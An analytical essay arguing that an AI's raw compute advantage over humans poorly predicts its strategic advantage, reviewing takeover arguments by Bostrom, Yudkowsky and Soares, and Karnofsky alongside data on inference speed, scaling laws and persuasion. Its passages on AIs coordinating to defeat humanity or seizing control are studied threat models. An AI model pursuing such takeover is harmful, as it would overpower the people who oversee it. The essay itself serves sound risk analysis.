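# Why raw compute advantage is a poor proxy for an AI's strategic advantage over humans

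## The argument from processing power and its five premises

Computers process information far faster than brains do. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even a fast neuron fires about a hundred times. Several writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) use this gap to predict how people would fare in a conflict with advanced machines. They divide one speed by the other, get a ratio in the thousands or millions, and expect a mind with that much more processing power to out-plan and so overpower humans. Whether the ratio is a good measure of the AI's advantage is a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous, and people can agree on the first while disagreeing on the second.

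### Terms

Compute means either processing capacity or the work done with it. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication, and the capacity in operations per second (FLOP/s). Writers in the 1990s often measured capacity in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A compute ratio is an AI's compute divided by the estimated compute of one human brain, or of many brains combined.

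Developers use training compute to build a model, running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference compute is used to run the finished model. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long, and each token takes some arithmetic. Whoever owns the chips can use them to process more tokens for one problem or to run more copies of the model at once. Serial speed is how fast one line of thought runs, while parallel copies are separate lines of thought running at the same time. A thousandfold compute ratio may therefore mean one thinker at a thousand times human speed, a thousand thinkers at human speed, or something in between.

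Strategic advantage is the ability to get one's way against opponents who resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology confers this depends on the situation, since one that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because the winner may have to withstand every later attack. A threat model is an explicit account of how harm would come about, including who acts, by what means and against which defences. An AI that helps a terrorist make a pathogen can do terrible harm without prevailing over anybody itself, whereas one that seizes a government has to beat the people who want to keep it.

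### Three forms of superintelligence

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group on the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it excels at tasks that its members can divide up and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* illustrates the speed form with a mind that invents general relativity within an hour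 of first thinking about the problem, and the collective form with a team of Einsteins.

Compute contributes to these three forms in very different ways. Faster chips give speed and more chips give copies, but the two are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person running at ten times normal speed, who would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Quality is even harder to measure against compute. Developers do get better models from more training compute, but there is no agreed meaning of "ten times the quality". Bostrom responds to such worries by arguing that any of the three forms could in time build the other two, so their "indirect reach" is the same. That may well be right over a long enough period, but it doesn't help predict how a particular system, with a particular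 amount of hardware, would do against particular opponents this year.

### The five premises

Getting from processing power to power over people takes five steps:

1. (Hardware) An AI commands many times the processing power of its human rivals.
2. (Thinking) That much more processing is that much more thinking.
3. (Performance) More thinking brings proportionally better answers and plans.
4. (Results) Better plans bring proportionally greater results in the world.
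5. (Power) Greater results mean power to prevail over humans.

The three middle premises turn an advantage in compute into an advantage in thinking, then in performance, then in results. Small departures from proportionality compound across these steps, so the final advantage can be much smaller than the compute ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that each step passes on only the square root of the ratio it receives. A compute ratio of 10,000 then becomes 100 times the thinking, 10 times the performance and a little over 3 times the results. More generally, if the steps raise the ratio *R* to the powers *a*, *b* and *c*, the gain in results is *R* to the power *abc*, and the argument in its simple form works only if *abc* is about one.

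Nobody has measured these exponents for strategy in general, and they need not be below one. A codebreaker may save an army by reading the enemy's orders an hour before an attack rather than an hour after it. Near such a threshold, a slight gain in speed brings a disproportionately large benefit. A single smooth exponent will not describe this, which is another reason to consider different kinds of task separately.

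The step to power over humans differs from the others because it depends on what the opponents have. Commenters on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) considered a team with a billion-dollar budget whose productivity suddenly soars. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, observed that a 10,000-fold gain would still leave the team with only a modest fraction of the world's output, and a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought this was the wrong test, because a project need not outproduce everybody if it can steal or gain control of the right small part of the economy, such as the armies. Christiano doubted that theft would go unanswered, and thought it more likely that someone would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast rise in capability could bring a decisive strategic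 advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. So even among people who take the danger seriously, a multiplier in the thousands did not settle who would win, and they argued about starting size, surprise and how others would respond.

### Who has argued this way, and how strongly

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the boldest claims for hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI performance improves at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI programs kept running on machines of about 1 MIPS, and in his view the field made little progress. After 1990, the power available to individual AI programs doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.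 Moravec put the human brain at 100 million MIPS and expected cheap computers to match it in the 2020s. In *Power and Presence*, a book chapter from the same year, he again argued that the growth of computing power sets the pace of progress in intelligent machines.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that Moravec's success stories (chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power was the limit there. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and Hanson saw no particular reason for progress on such problems to track hardware. Moravec stood by his view for the circumstances of the day, but granted that if somebody gave a few researchers a hundred trillion operations per second overnight, other bottlenecks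 would become important. He also considered a scenario in which ten researchers out of a thousand keep their jobs and each gets a machine costing a hundred times as much, and concluded that ten people could not get through enough trial and error. The argument from processing power is about enormous jumps in computing power, and for jumps that large the leading advocate of hardware no longer held that progress would be proportional to it.

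Bostrom made a similar argument in 1998. He estimated that the brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and he attributed the disappointments of earlier AI to its hardware. The computers of the 1970s had about the power of insects and, he wrote, "approximately insect-level intelligence". He also argued that once human-level AI existed, faster chips alone would lead to a "weak superintelligence", which by his definition would be much faster than a human brain but have about the same abilities.

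The most vivid figures are in the 2014 book, in a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. A brain emulation, a working software copy of a human brain, could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon if it ran at 10,000 times normal speed. At a million times normal speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These are claims about hardware and thinking, and they follow from the assumed speed by little more than arithmetic. They do not establish how good the thesis would be, or what anyone could do with a thousand years of thought while only a day passed in the outside world. In the same passage, a falling teacup seems to the fast mind to take hours to reach the carpet, and anything else it had to wait for in the outside world would also seem slow.

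*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book, gives a reason to expect more thinking to produce more results. It says that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If so, adding more of it should speed up that development. Ajeya Cotra, who has written influential forecasts of AI progress, has a similar view. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes and questions her view that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably invent technologies radically faster than people could, and would reach molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft near the speed of light within a year or two.

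None of these works sets out all five premises in proportional form. The argument is a composite, so it would be unfair to refute it and claim to have answered the people who supplied its parts. The more careful people who expect AI to win do not need this argument.

The best-known case is that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, they write that AIs could think 10,000 times faster than a human even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations. But they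 offer this figure as a bound on what is physically possible, and their conclusion does not depend on it. They argue that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, because groups of humans, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have repeatedly turned relatively small advantages into dominance.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the same site, also says that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. Replacing the horse with a car ten times as fast cuts the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, making it two and a half times as fast. No car could make it more than three times as fast, because the other hour isn't spent travelling. It goes on to argue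 that a clever enough reasoner would find ways round most such delays, a claim that has to be judged on evidence about how weak the bottlenecks are.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky bases his argument instead on the number of AIs, which he assumes are no cleverer than people. Training such a system takes far more compute than running it, so he estimates that the compute used to train the first one could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, before the AIs earn any money to rent more machines. If they coordinated against humanity, he thinks, they could win. Compute still matters in this argument because it determines how many AIs can run. If each copy needed a thousand times more compute, the initial population would shrink to that of a medium-sized city, and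 the argument would depend much more on how fast that population could grow.

These versions require only that the AI's superiority in something that matters pass the threshold needed to overcome any resistance. A large compute ratio then gives the argument a margin of safety. If the ratio is 10,000, much of the advantage can be lost between the hardware and the battlefield and still leave enough. This is a better use of the ratio than treating strategic advantage as proportional to compute, but it requires some idea of how much advantage is lost and how much is enough, and the ratio provides neither.

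### What a proxy must do, and two theses

A proxy is a quantity used in place of another that is harder to measure. The compute ratio is a good proxy for strategic advantage only if the side with more compute usually has the greater advantage, and a ratio of a million indicates a much larger advantage than a ratio of ten.

The argument's own advocates supply awkward cases for the ranking premise. Bostrom noted that whales and dolphins have much bigger cortices than humans but no human-level language or abstract understanding. Moravec rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at one thirtieth of a human brain. He explained the win by supposing that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with only one thirtieth efficiency. He may be right, but then the ratio predicts nothing unless we know how efficiently each side uses its hardware on the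 task, and those efficiencies vary wildly. Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that people doing mental arithmetic use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes what hundreds, suitably rewired, could do in milliseconds. The shopping trip is a counterexample to the size premise, since a tenfold improvement in one part produced only a two-and-a-half-fold improvement overall.

Among systems of the same kind doing the same task, more compute often goes with better performance, and a forecaster who ignored it would do worse. But compute is a poor proxy when comparing unlike minds across many tasks and against an opponent, which is the kind of comparison the argument from processing power requires.

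Even if an AI's strategic advantage cannot be inferred from its compute ratio, it does not follow that the advantage will be small. A bad measure can err in either direction. An AI with a millionfold lead in compute might lose for lack of time, materials or allies, and an AI with no lead might win by finding a weakness that nobody was guarding. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that results scale with speed of thought and still expect humanity to lose.

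The weak and strong theses also need different evidence. Cases in which compute and strategic advantage do not go together are sufficient to support the weak thesis, if they are common enough and relevant to real conflicts. Defending the strong thesis requires estimating the strategic advantage itself, along every route by which an AI might gain it.

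## What a compute ratio measures

A transistor switches faster than a neuron fires, but turning that into a ratio between an AI and a person requires deciding what to count. Writers have variously counted switches, arithmetic operations and words. Two ways of estimating how many people one company's chips could stand in for differ by a factor of several hundred, even though the chips are the same.

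### The 10,000-fold figure

Yudkowsky and Soares start from a billion switches a second and allow a thousand switches in a row for each neural spike, which gives the equivalent of a million spikes a second. A fast neuron spikes 100 times a second, so their figure is 10,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares intend the figure of a thousand to be generous. If Anyone Builds It starts with a naive model of the brain, in which each neuron is either firing or not and hard-wired circuits determine which neurons fire next. Such a device would run at the speed of its transistors, but they grant that it probably could not do a brain's work, because real spikes differ in strength and timing and a hard-wired brain cannot learn. So they allow hundreds of transistors for each neuron's state and a thousand state changes in a row for each spike. This still leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron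 spikes. Scientists have no agreed figure for that, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if the longest unavoidable chain of steps needed well over a thousand transistor flips.

The words "in a row" mean that the calculation is about serial speed, and it assumes builders can use as many transistors as they like. It doesn't estimate how much compute a brain's worth of thinking takes, and Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly deny that they are predicting what a full simulation would require. The figure is hard to fault as a claim about what physics permits, and the slower speed of today's chatbots doesn't refute it. But the argument from processing power requires a ratio for an AI that somebody actually runs.

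### From clock speed to tokens per second

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* explains why a language model runs far slower than that.

A chip does very little in one clock tick. On Nvidia's A100, fetching data from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. A language model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which combine one large grid of numbers with another. Because of these and other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes an A100 about 4.5 microseconds, and one big enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy takes at least roughly 100 microseconds. A typical large model has about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in each, and every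 multiplication has to wait for the previous one. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds to produce one token, so a single line of thought runs at no more than about 50 tokens a second. The chip's huge FLOP/s capacity lets it serve many other users in the same 20 milliseconds.

The limit of 50 tokens a second is partly economic. If an owner could spread the model over enough chips for every multiplication to take the minimum 4.5 microseconds, and if passing results between the chips took no time, the same calculation would give over 1,000 tokens a second, but most of the arithmetic units would be idle.

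A commenter on Erdil's post who works on AI chips took this much further, proposing that a model with a separate multiplying circuit for every connection could run one to two million times faster than a brain. He calculated that a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. Another participant objected that a single chip with 10^15 such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Because light takes time to cross a chip that size, its parts could stay synchronized at no more than about 300,000 cycles a second, or 300 times the commenter's figure for the brain. The commenter replied that engineers would use thousands of smaller chips with optical links, but he also thought nobody would build such a machine soon, because slower systems that share their hardware earn far more from the same silicon. A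 very fast mind may therefore be physically possible, but it would use silicon that could run hundreds of thousands of slower ones.

Measured speeds have risen since Erdil wrote, though not by orders of magnitude, and the gains are going mainly into parallel capacity. In November 2026, the industry benchmark MLPerf Endpoints published results for Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest 72-chip rack. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the system gave each user 160.9 tokens a second when handling five requests at once. With 1,536 requests, each user got only 31.9 tokens a second, but total output was sixty times higher, at nearly 49,000 tokens a second. Nvidia likewise quotes 160 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, and advertises how many more such users each megawatt can serve.

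Epoch AI puts human thinking at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or roughly 8 a second. On that basis, a model running at 160.9 tokens a second is about 19 times as fast as a person, and one running at 31.9 is about 4 times as fast. A model can also run 24 hours a day, which triples its daily output. These advantages are substantial, but hundreds of times smaller than 10,000.

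Even the factor of 19 is based on the assumption that a model's token is worth as much as a person's. Epoch AI also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, while Epoch estimates that the person gets through 30,000. A model writing those tokens one after another at 160.9 a second would finish in between ten minutes and an hour and three quarters. At 31.9 a second, it would take between 52 minutes and almost nine hours. A model can therefore produce words many times faster than a person and still take longer to finish the job. These times are only a rough guide, because GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models may need fewer tokens.

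Models read much faster than they write, because they can process a whole prompt at once but must write their tokens one at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how an earlier Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, would run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights (the internal numbers set in training). The arithmetic for reading 8,000 tokens takes about a millisecond of the rack's time, or more realistically a few milliseconds, given the inefficiencies Epoch found in real test runs. A person reading 8 tokens a second would need over a quarter of an hour, so the rack is more than 100,000 times as fast. Bostrom's superfast mind reads and writes faster by the same multiplier, but existing models do not. The same rack writes perhaps 20 times faster than a person, so no single number describes how much faster it "thinks".

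Epoch's calculations also show why more FLOP/s may do little to speed up a single line of thought. To write each token, the rack has to move the model's weights and stored data about the text so far from memory to the arithmetic units. With a hundred users sharing the rack, moving the data takes about 0.9 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes only about a twentieth of that, so doubling the speed of the arithmetic would barely help. The rack can use its spare arithmetic capacity to serve more users. At about 870 users, the arithmetic takes as long as moving the data, and adding more users only slows down the responses.

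### Brains in FLOP/s

Erdil suggests that comparing total operations per second is fairer than comparing clock speeds. He thinks that if all the AIs in the world performed orders of magnitude more operations per second than all the humans, there would be a good case that AI cognition had become faster in an important sense. This comparison requires an estimate of how many operations per second the brain performs, and such estimates are very uncertain.

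Joe Carlsmith's report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough attempt. One of his methods starts from the spikes that neurons send each other. Roughly 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach the brain's synapses every second, and reproducing the effect of each might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these ranges gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, which he warned might be very hard to create. Bostrom's and Moravec's older estimates fall inside the same range. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at its peak, so one chip has the compute of 200 brains at the low end of the range, two brains at 10^15, and a fiftieth of a brain at the high end.

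Analysts add up the world's AI chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (8-bit numbers are short, low-precision numbers that suit AI work). In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) later reported Epoch's finding that the largest AI data centres had the capacity of about 12 million H100s in July, roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies a total of about 44 million. That total looks a little high, because Epoch AI finds that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate 15 million in January would have become about 27 million by July. The difference hardly matters for a comparison that spans a factor of 10,000.

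Forty-four million H100s could perform about 9 × 10^22 operations per second. Against the eight billion people alive, that gives the following ratios.

| FLOP/s of one brain | FLOP/s of eight billion brains | AI chips against humanity, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 8 × 10^22 | about equal |
| 10^15 | 8 × 10^24 | humanity ahead by about 90 to 1 |
| 10^17 | 8 × 10^26 | humanity ahead by about 9,000 to 1 |

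On the central estimate, the Hardware premise is false if the rival is humanity as a whole, but it may soon become true. If the chip stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year Epoch measured, it will pass the central estimate in under five years and the highest in under ten. It already matches the lowest. Because of a disagreement about synapses, an analyst who treated the compute ratio as a measure of power would have to place the crossover anywhere between now and the mid-2030s.

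All three rows also overstate the computing power that chips deliver in practice, because they use peak speeds. Epoch AI assumes that chips serving language models achieve between 5 and 30 per cent of their peak. The brains counted include those of infants and people who are asleep.

AI's abilities do not closely follow these ratios. The ratio can badly understate what AI can do. AI systems have perhaps a ninetieth of humanity's compute, and most of that is used for other things, yet this year they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Arithmetic is an even clearer case. Erdil estimates that computers are at least ten orders of magnitude better than people at multiplying large numbers, on hardware with a tiny fraction of a brain's estimated compute. But the ratio can also overstate AI's abilities. On the central estimate, the chips OpenAI used to run its models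 in late 2025 had the peak compute of about a million brains. A year later, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch tested six leading models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Counting digital workers

Perhaps the problem is using the brain's FLOP/s, and it would be better to measure the work produced. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried this for OpenAI, estimating how many "digital workers" the company's hardware could supply for tasks that AI could already do.

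Epoch based its estimate on about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for around 10^25 operations a day at realistic rates of use. GPT-5 probably needs between 100 billion and 600 billion operations per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of messages people send to ChatGPT gave about 20 trillion. Epoch combined the two to get a median of 19 trillion.

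If each of those tokens were worth one human token, they would amount to the daily thinking of about 80 million people. Epoch did not trust that equivalence, so it made a second estimate from the METR tasks. At 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour's work, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would do the work of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

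Epoch then estimated the number of workers using the older method, which starts from the brain's compute. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 10^25 operations a day is enough for only about 100,000 workers. That is 70 times smaller than Epoch's token-based estimate of 7 million, not around 500 times smaller as the article states. Part of the remaining gap arises because the brain calculation counts 24 hours of brain activity per worker, while the token calculation counts only eight hours of work. If both used an eight-hour day, the brain method would give about 350,000 workers and the gap would be a factor of 20.

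The gap arises because a brain and GPT-5 use different numbers of operations per token and different numbers of tokens per task. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second while thinking 8 tokens a second uses about 10^14 operations per token. GPT-5 uses several hundred times fewer, but it loses much of this advantage on the METR tasks, where it needs 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person. Both quantities depend on the model and the kind of work. Epoch notes, for example, that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need.

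That is a serious problem for the Thinking premise. The same chips are equivalent to 100,000 people or 80 million, depending on how one converts processing into thought, and the hardware doesn't determine which conversion is right. Epoch's median is a more sensible guide than either extreme, since half of it is based on tasks that somebody completed, but its interval still spans a factor of 750. The median also applies only to work that the models can do. They failed at some tasks however much inference compute they used, so for those tasks the number of digital workers was zero.

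Seven million workers would still be a very large organisation. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million, and the leading AI companies together had perhaps 10,000 employees at the time. For anyone worried about a company using its chips for a single problem, such as AI research, the token count is more alarming than the brain count and probably more realistic.

### Why Epoch built another measure

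FLOP/s is a poor guide even for comparing one computer chip with another. *Inference Performance Index* (Li 2026), published by Epoch AI in November 2026, introduced a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies' description of the results, Nvidia's GB300 chip performs 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but has about 25 times the capacity for the work of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps. Two systems built from the same generation of silicon differ by a factor of 1.9 per chip because one links 72 chips into a group and the other links eight.

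Li's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold. Someone who tracked only compute would have underestimated agent capacity at the end of the year by nearly half. Here too, a modest compute ratio can lead people to underestimate an AI.

The length of the input has an equally large effect. Epoch's article on the compute crunch estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips that existed at the end of 2025, about 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, could together have written 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens, which is closer to what a software agent handles, the figure falls to 500 million. Eight billion people thinking at 8 tokens a second would produce about 65 billion. On this measure, humanity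 was ahead by about 3 to 1 with the shorter input and 130 to 1 with the longer.

Some of the processing repeats earlier work rather than doing any new thinking. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius tested an eight-GPU machine on recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. When the machine relied on the chips' own memory, 60 per cent of the work of reading prompts went into recomputing results from earlier in the session that it had no room to keep. Adding shared storage raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. The chips' arithmetic capacity, and so the compute ratio, did not change.

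### What more copies add

Extra hardware mostly adds parallel copies, so a large compute ratio today is much more like having many moderately fast thinkers than one extremely fast one. The newest Nvidia rack can run five lines of thought at about 19 times human speed, or 1,536 at about 4 times. Measured in tokens, the five match the output of about 100 people, and the 1,536 match that of nearly 6,000.

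Whether 6,000 copies of one model are worth 6,000 people depends on the job. If they are translating thousands of separate documents, each copy adds its full share. They add much less to a single difficult judgement, because they share the same weights and learned from the same data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Correlated errors limit how much accuracy extra copies can add. Suppose *n* copies each estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that a rival will retaliate, and average their answers. Suppose also that their errors are equally large and that the correlation between any two of them is *ρ* (zero if the errors are unrelated, one if they are identical). By a standard result in statistics, the average is then only as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimators. This number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, however large *n* becomes. If the correlation is 0.1,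 the average of a hundred copies is as accurate as that of about nine independent estimators, and the average of a million copies is as accurate as that of about ten.

The value of 0.1 is only illustrative. Giving the copies different instructions or information would lower the correlation, and using several unrelated models would probably lower it further. Human experts also share errors, because they have read the same books and listened to one another, but they differ in upbringing, training and experience without anyone having to arrange it.

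Being copies could also help AIs learn. Epoch AI points out that if millions of digital workers could learn on the job and share what they learned, they would accumulate knowledge much faster than people, who teach one another slowly. In a conflict, though, their uniformity would be a liability, because a trick that deceived one copy would probably deceive most of the others.

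## How performance grows with more thinking

The Performance premise is that if extra hardware gives an AI more thinking, however one does the conversion, its answers and plans improve in proportion. AI developers have studied this closely to learn what they will get for their spending. Each tenfold increase in compute usually adds the same amount to performance as the last, or less, and falls far short of multiplying it by ten. Critics are partly right that this depends on how one measures performance.

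### Scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The model gives every possible token a probability, and its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. A scaling law describes how the loss *L* falls as training compute *C* grows:

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

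The floor, *L*₀, is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is not fully predictable. The rest is excess loss, and the exponent *α* determines how fast it shrinks. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a floor of 1.7, an *A* of 1070 and an exponent of 0.155, all derived from DeepMind's experiments with its Chinchilla model. These values give the following losses.

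| Training compute (FLOP) | Excess loss | Total loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.85 | 2.55 | 12.8 |
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 2.12 | 8.3 |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 6.7 |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 1.80 | 6.0 |

The last column converts the loss into a number of equally likely tokens. A model with a loss of 1.80 is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six.

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the excess loss, the part above the irreducible floor, by 30 per cent. Halving the excess loss takes nearly 90 times the compute. With 10,000 times the compute, it is about 4 times smaller, and with a million times, about 8.5 times smaller. The total loss falls even more slowly, because the floor makes up more of it as compute grows. Ten times more compute cuts the total by a tenth at 10^20 FLOP, but by little more than 2 per cent at 10^25 FLOP. According to *Problems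 with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), with enough compute the floor makes up essentially all of the loss, and it no longer matters how developers divide their budget between model size and data.

Scaling laws are accurate enough to plan with. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Estimates of the exponent vary more, partly because some studies leave out the floor. The same paper's survey finds values of about 0.05 in nearly all of those studies, and in one case including a floor raised the exponent from 0.067 to 0.120. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can understate the exponent more than twofold. All of these values are still far below one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that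 a scaling law describes only the range that researchers have tested, so it is unreliable for compute ratios far outside that range.

### Thinking for longer

More training compute makes a model better at thinking, and more inference compute lets it think for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite a proposal that the two can substitute for each other, so that halving a model's training compute and doubling its inference compute leaves its performance about the same. If that is right, thinking for longer has the same diminishing returns as training.

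One simple way to spend inference compute is to let a model try the same problem many times and check each answer. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a formula that often fits the share of a test's problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

log(share) ≈ *a* × *k*^*b*, with *a* and *b* both negative

With the illustrative values *a* = −3 and *b* = −0.3, one attempt per problem solves 5 per cent of the test, ten attempts solve 22 per cent, a hundred solve 47, a thousand solve 69 and ten thousand solve 83. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 14 and 25 percentage points, so over this range the share solved grows roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. The gains must shrink as the share approaches 100 per cent.

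The curve for a single problem can be much steeper. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent after a hundred attempts and almost 100 per cent after a thousand. But a test contains problems of very different difficulty, and once the easier ones are solved, the extra attempts go to problems where each attempt has only a tiny chance of success.

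Repeated attempts also help only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. Attacks on software often have such a check, because an intruder either gets in or doesn't, but nobody can check a plan for winning a war this way before carrying it out. Fogelson and colleagues report that even on METR's software tasks, extra inference compute has so far brought sharply diminishing returns.

### A growing lead in spending and a shrinking lead in performance

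Gundlach and colleagues apply the scaling law to a race between two developers. The first always has $1,000 to spend on training a model. The second starts with $1,000 and multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. So the first developer's effective compute grows almost 4-fold a year and the second's grows 14-fold.

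With the exponent of 0.155, the big developer's lead peaks after about three years and four months, when it is spending 70 times as much as its rival and its loss is 0.20 lower. After ten years it is spending about 340,000 times as much, or some $340 million, but its lead has shrunk to 0.09 because its loss is already close to the floor and the small developer is catching up. For most of the race, the lead in performance shrinks as the compute ratio grows.

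The timing depends heavily on the model's assumptions. With an older exponent of 0.057, the lead peaks after about ten years. The model also assumes everyone shares the same algorithmic progress, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that leading companies may keep their best ideas secret, which would slow the followers down. The evidence from real models is mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models overall with the best that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens, the gap on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, closed quickly. When they used the number of weights as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed steady or growing.

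A lead of 0.09 is not negligible either. *Meek Models* includes a formula for how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95 per cent confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The formula gives about 13 tokens when the lead is at its peak and still only about 30 after ten years.

The biggest assumption is that the objective stays fixed. Human text draws on a limited range of abilities, and a model that has learned the common ones has only rarer ones left to learn. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and data generated by models. Both can teach skills that human text doesn't contain, and Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their result holds for these methods. They also make an exception for contests, because an adversary can look for situations that its competitor knows little about, and a tiny difference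 in average loss may then decide the outcome. These exceptions cover much of what a dangerous AI would do, so the result is better evidence about chatbots than about AIs in conflict with humans.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is closer to power over people than text prediction is. To measure how persuasion grows with model size, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 messages on ten political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 American adults. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale, and each tenfold increase in the number of weights added about 2.9 points. Larger models seemed more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. The leading models already did both perfectly, so the researchers expected persuasiveness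 to level off soon.

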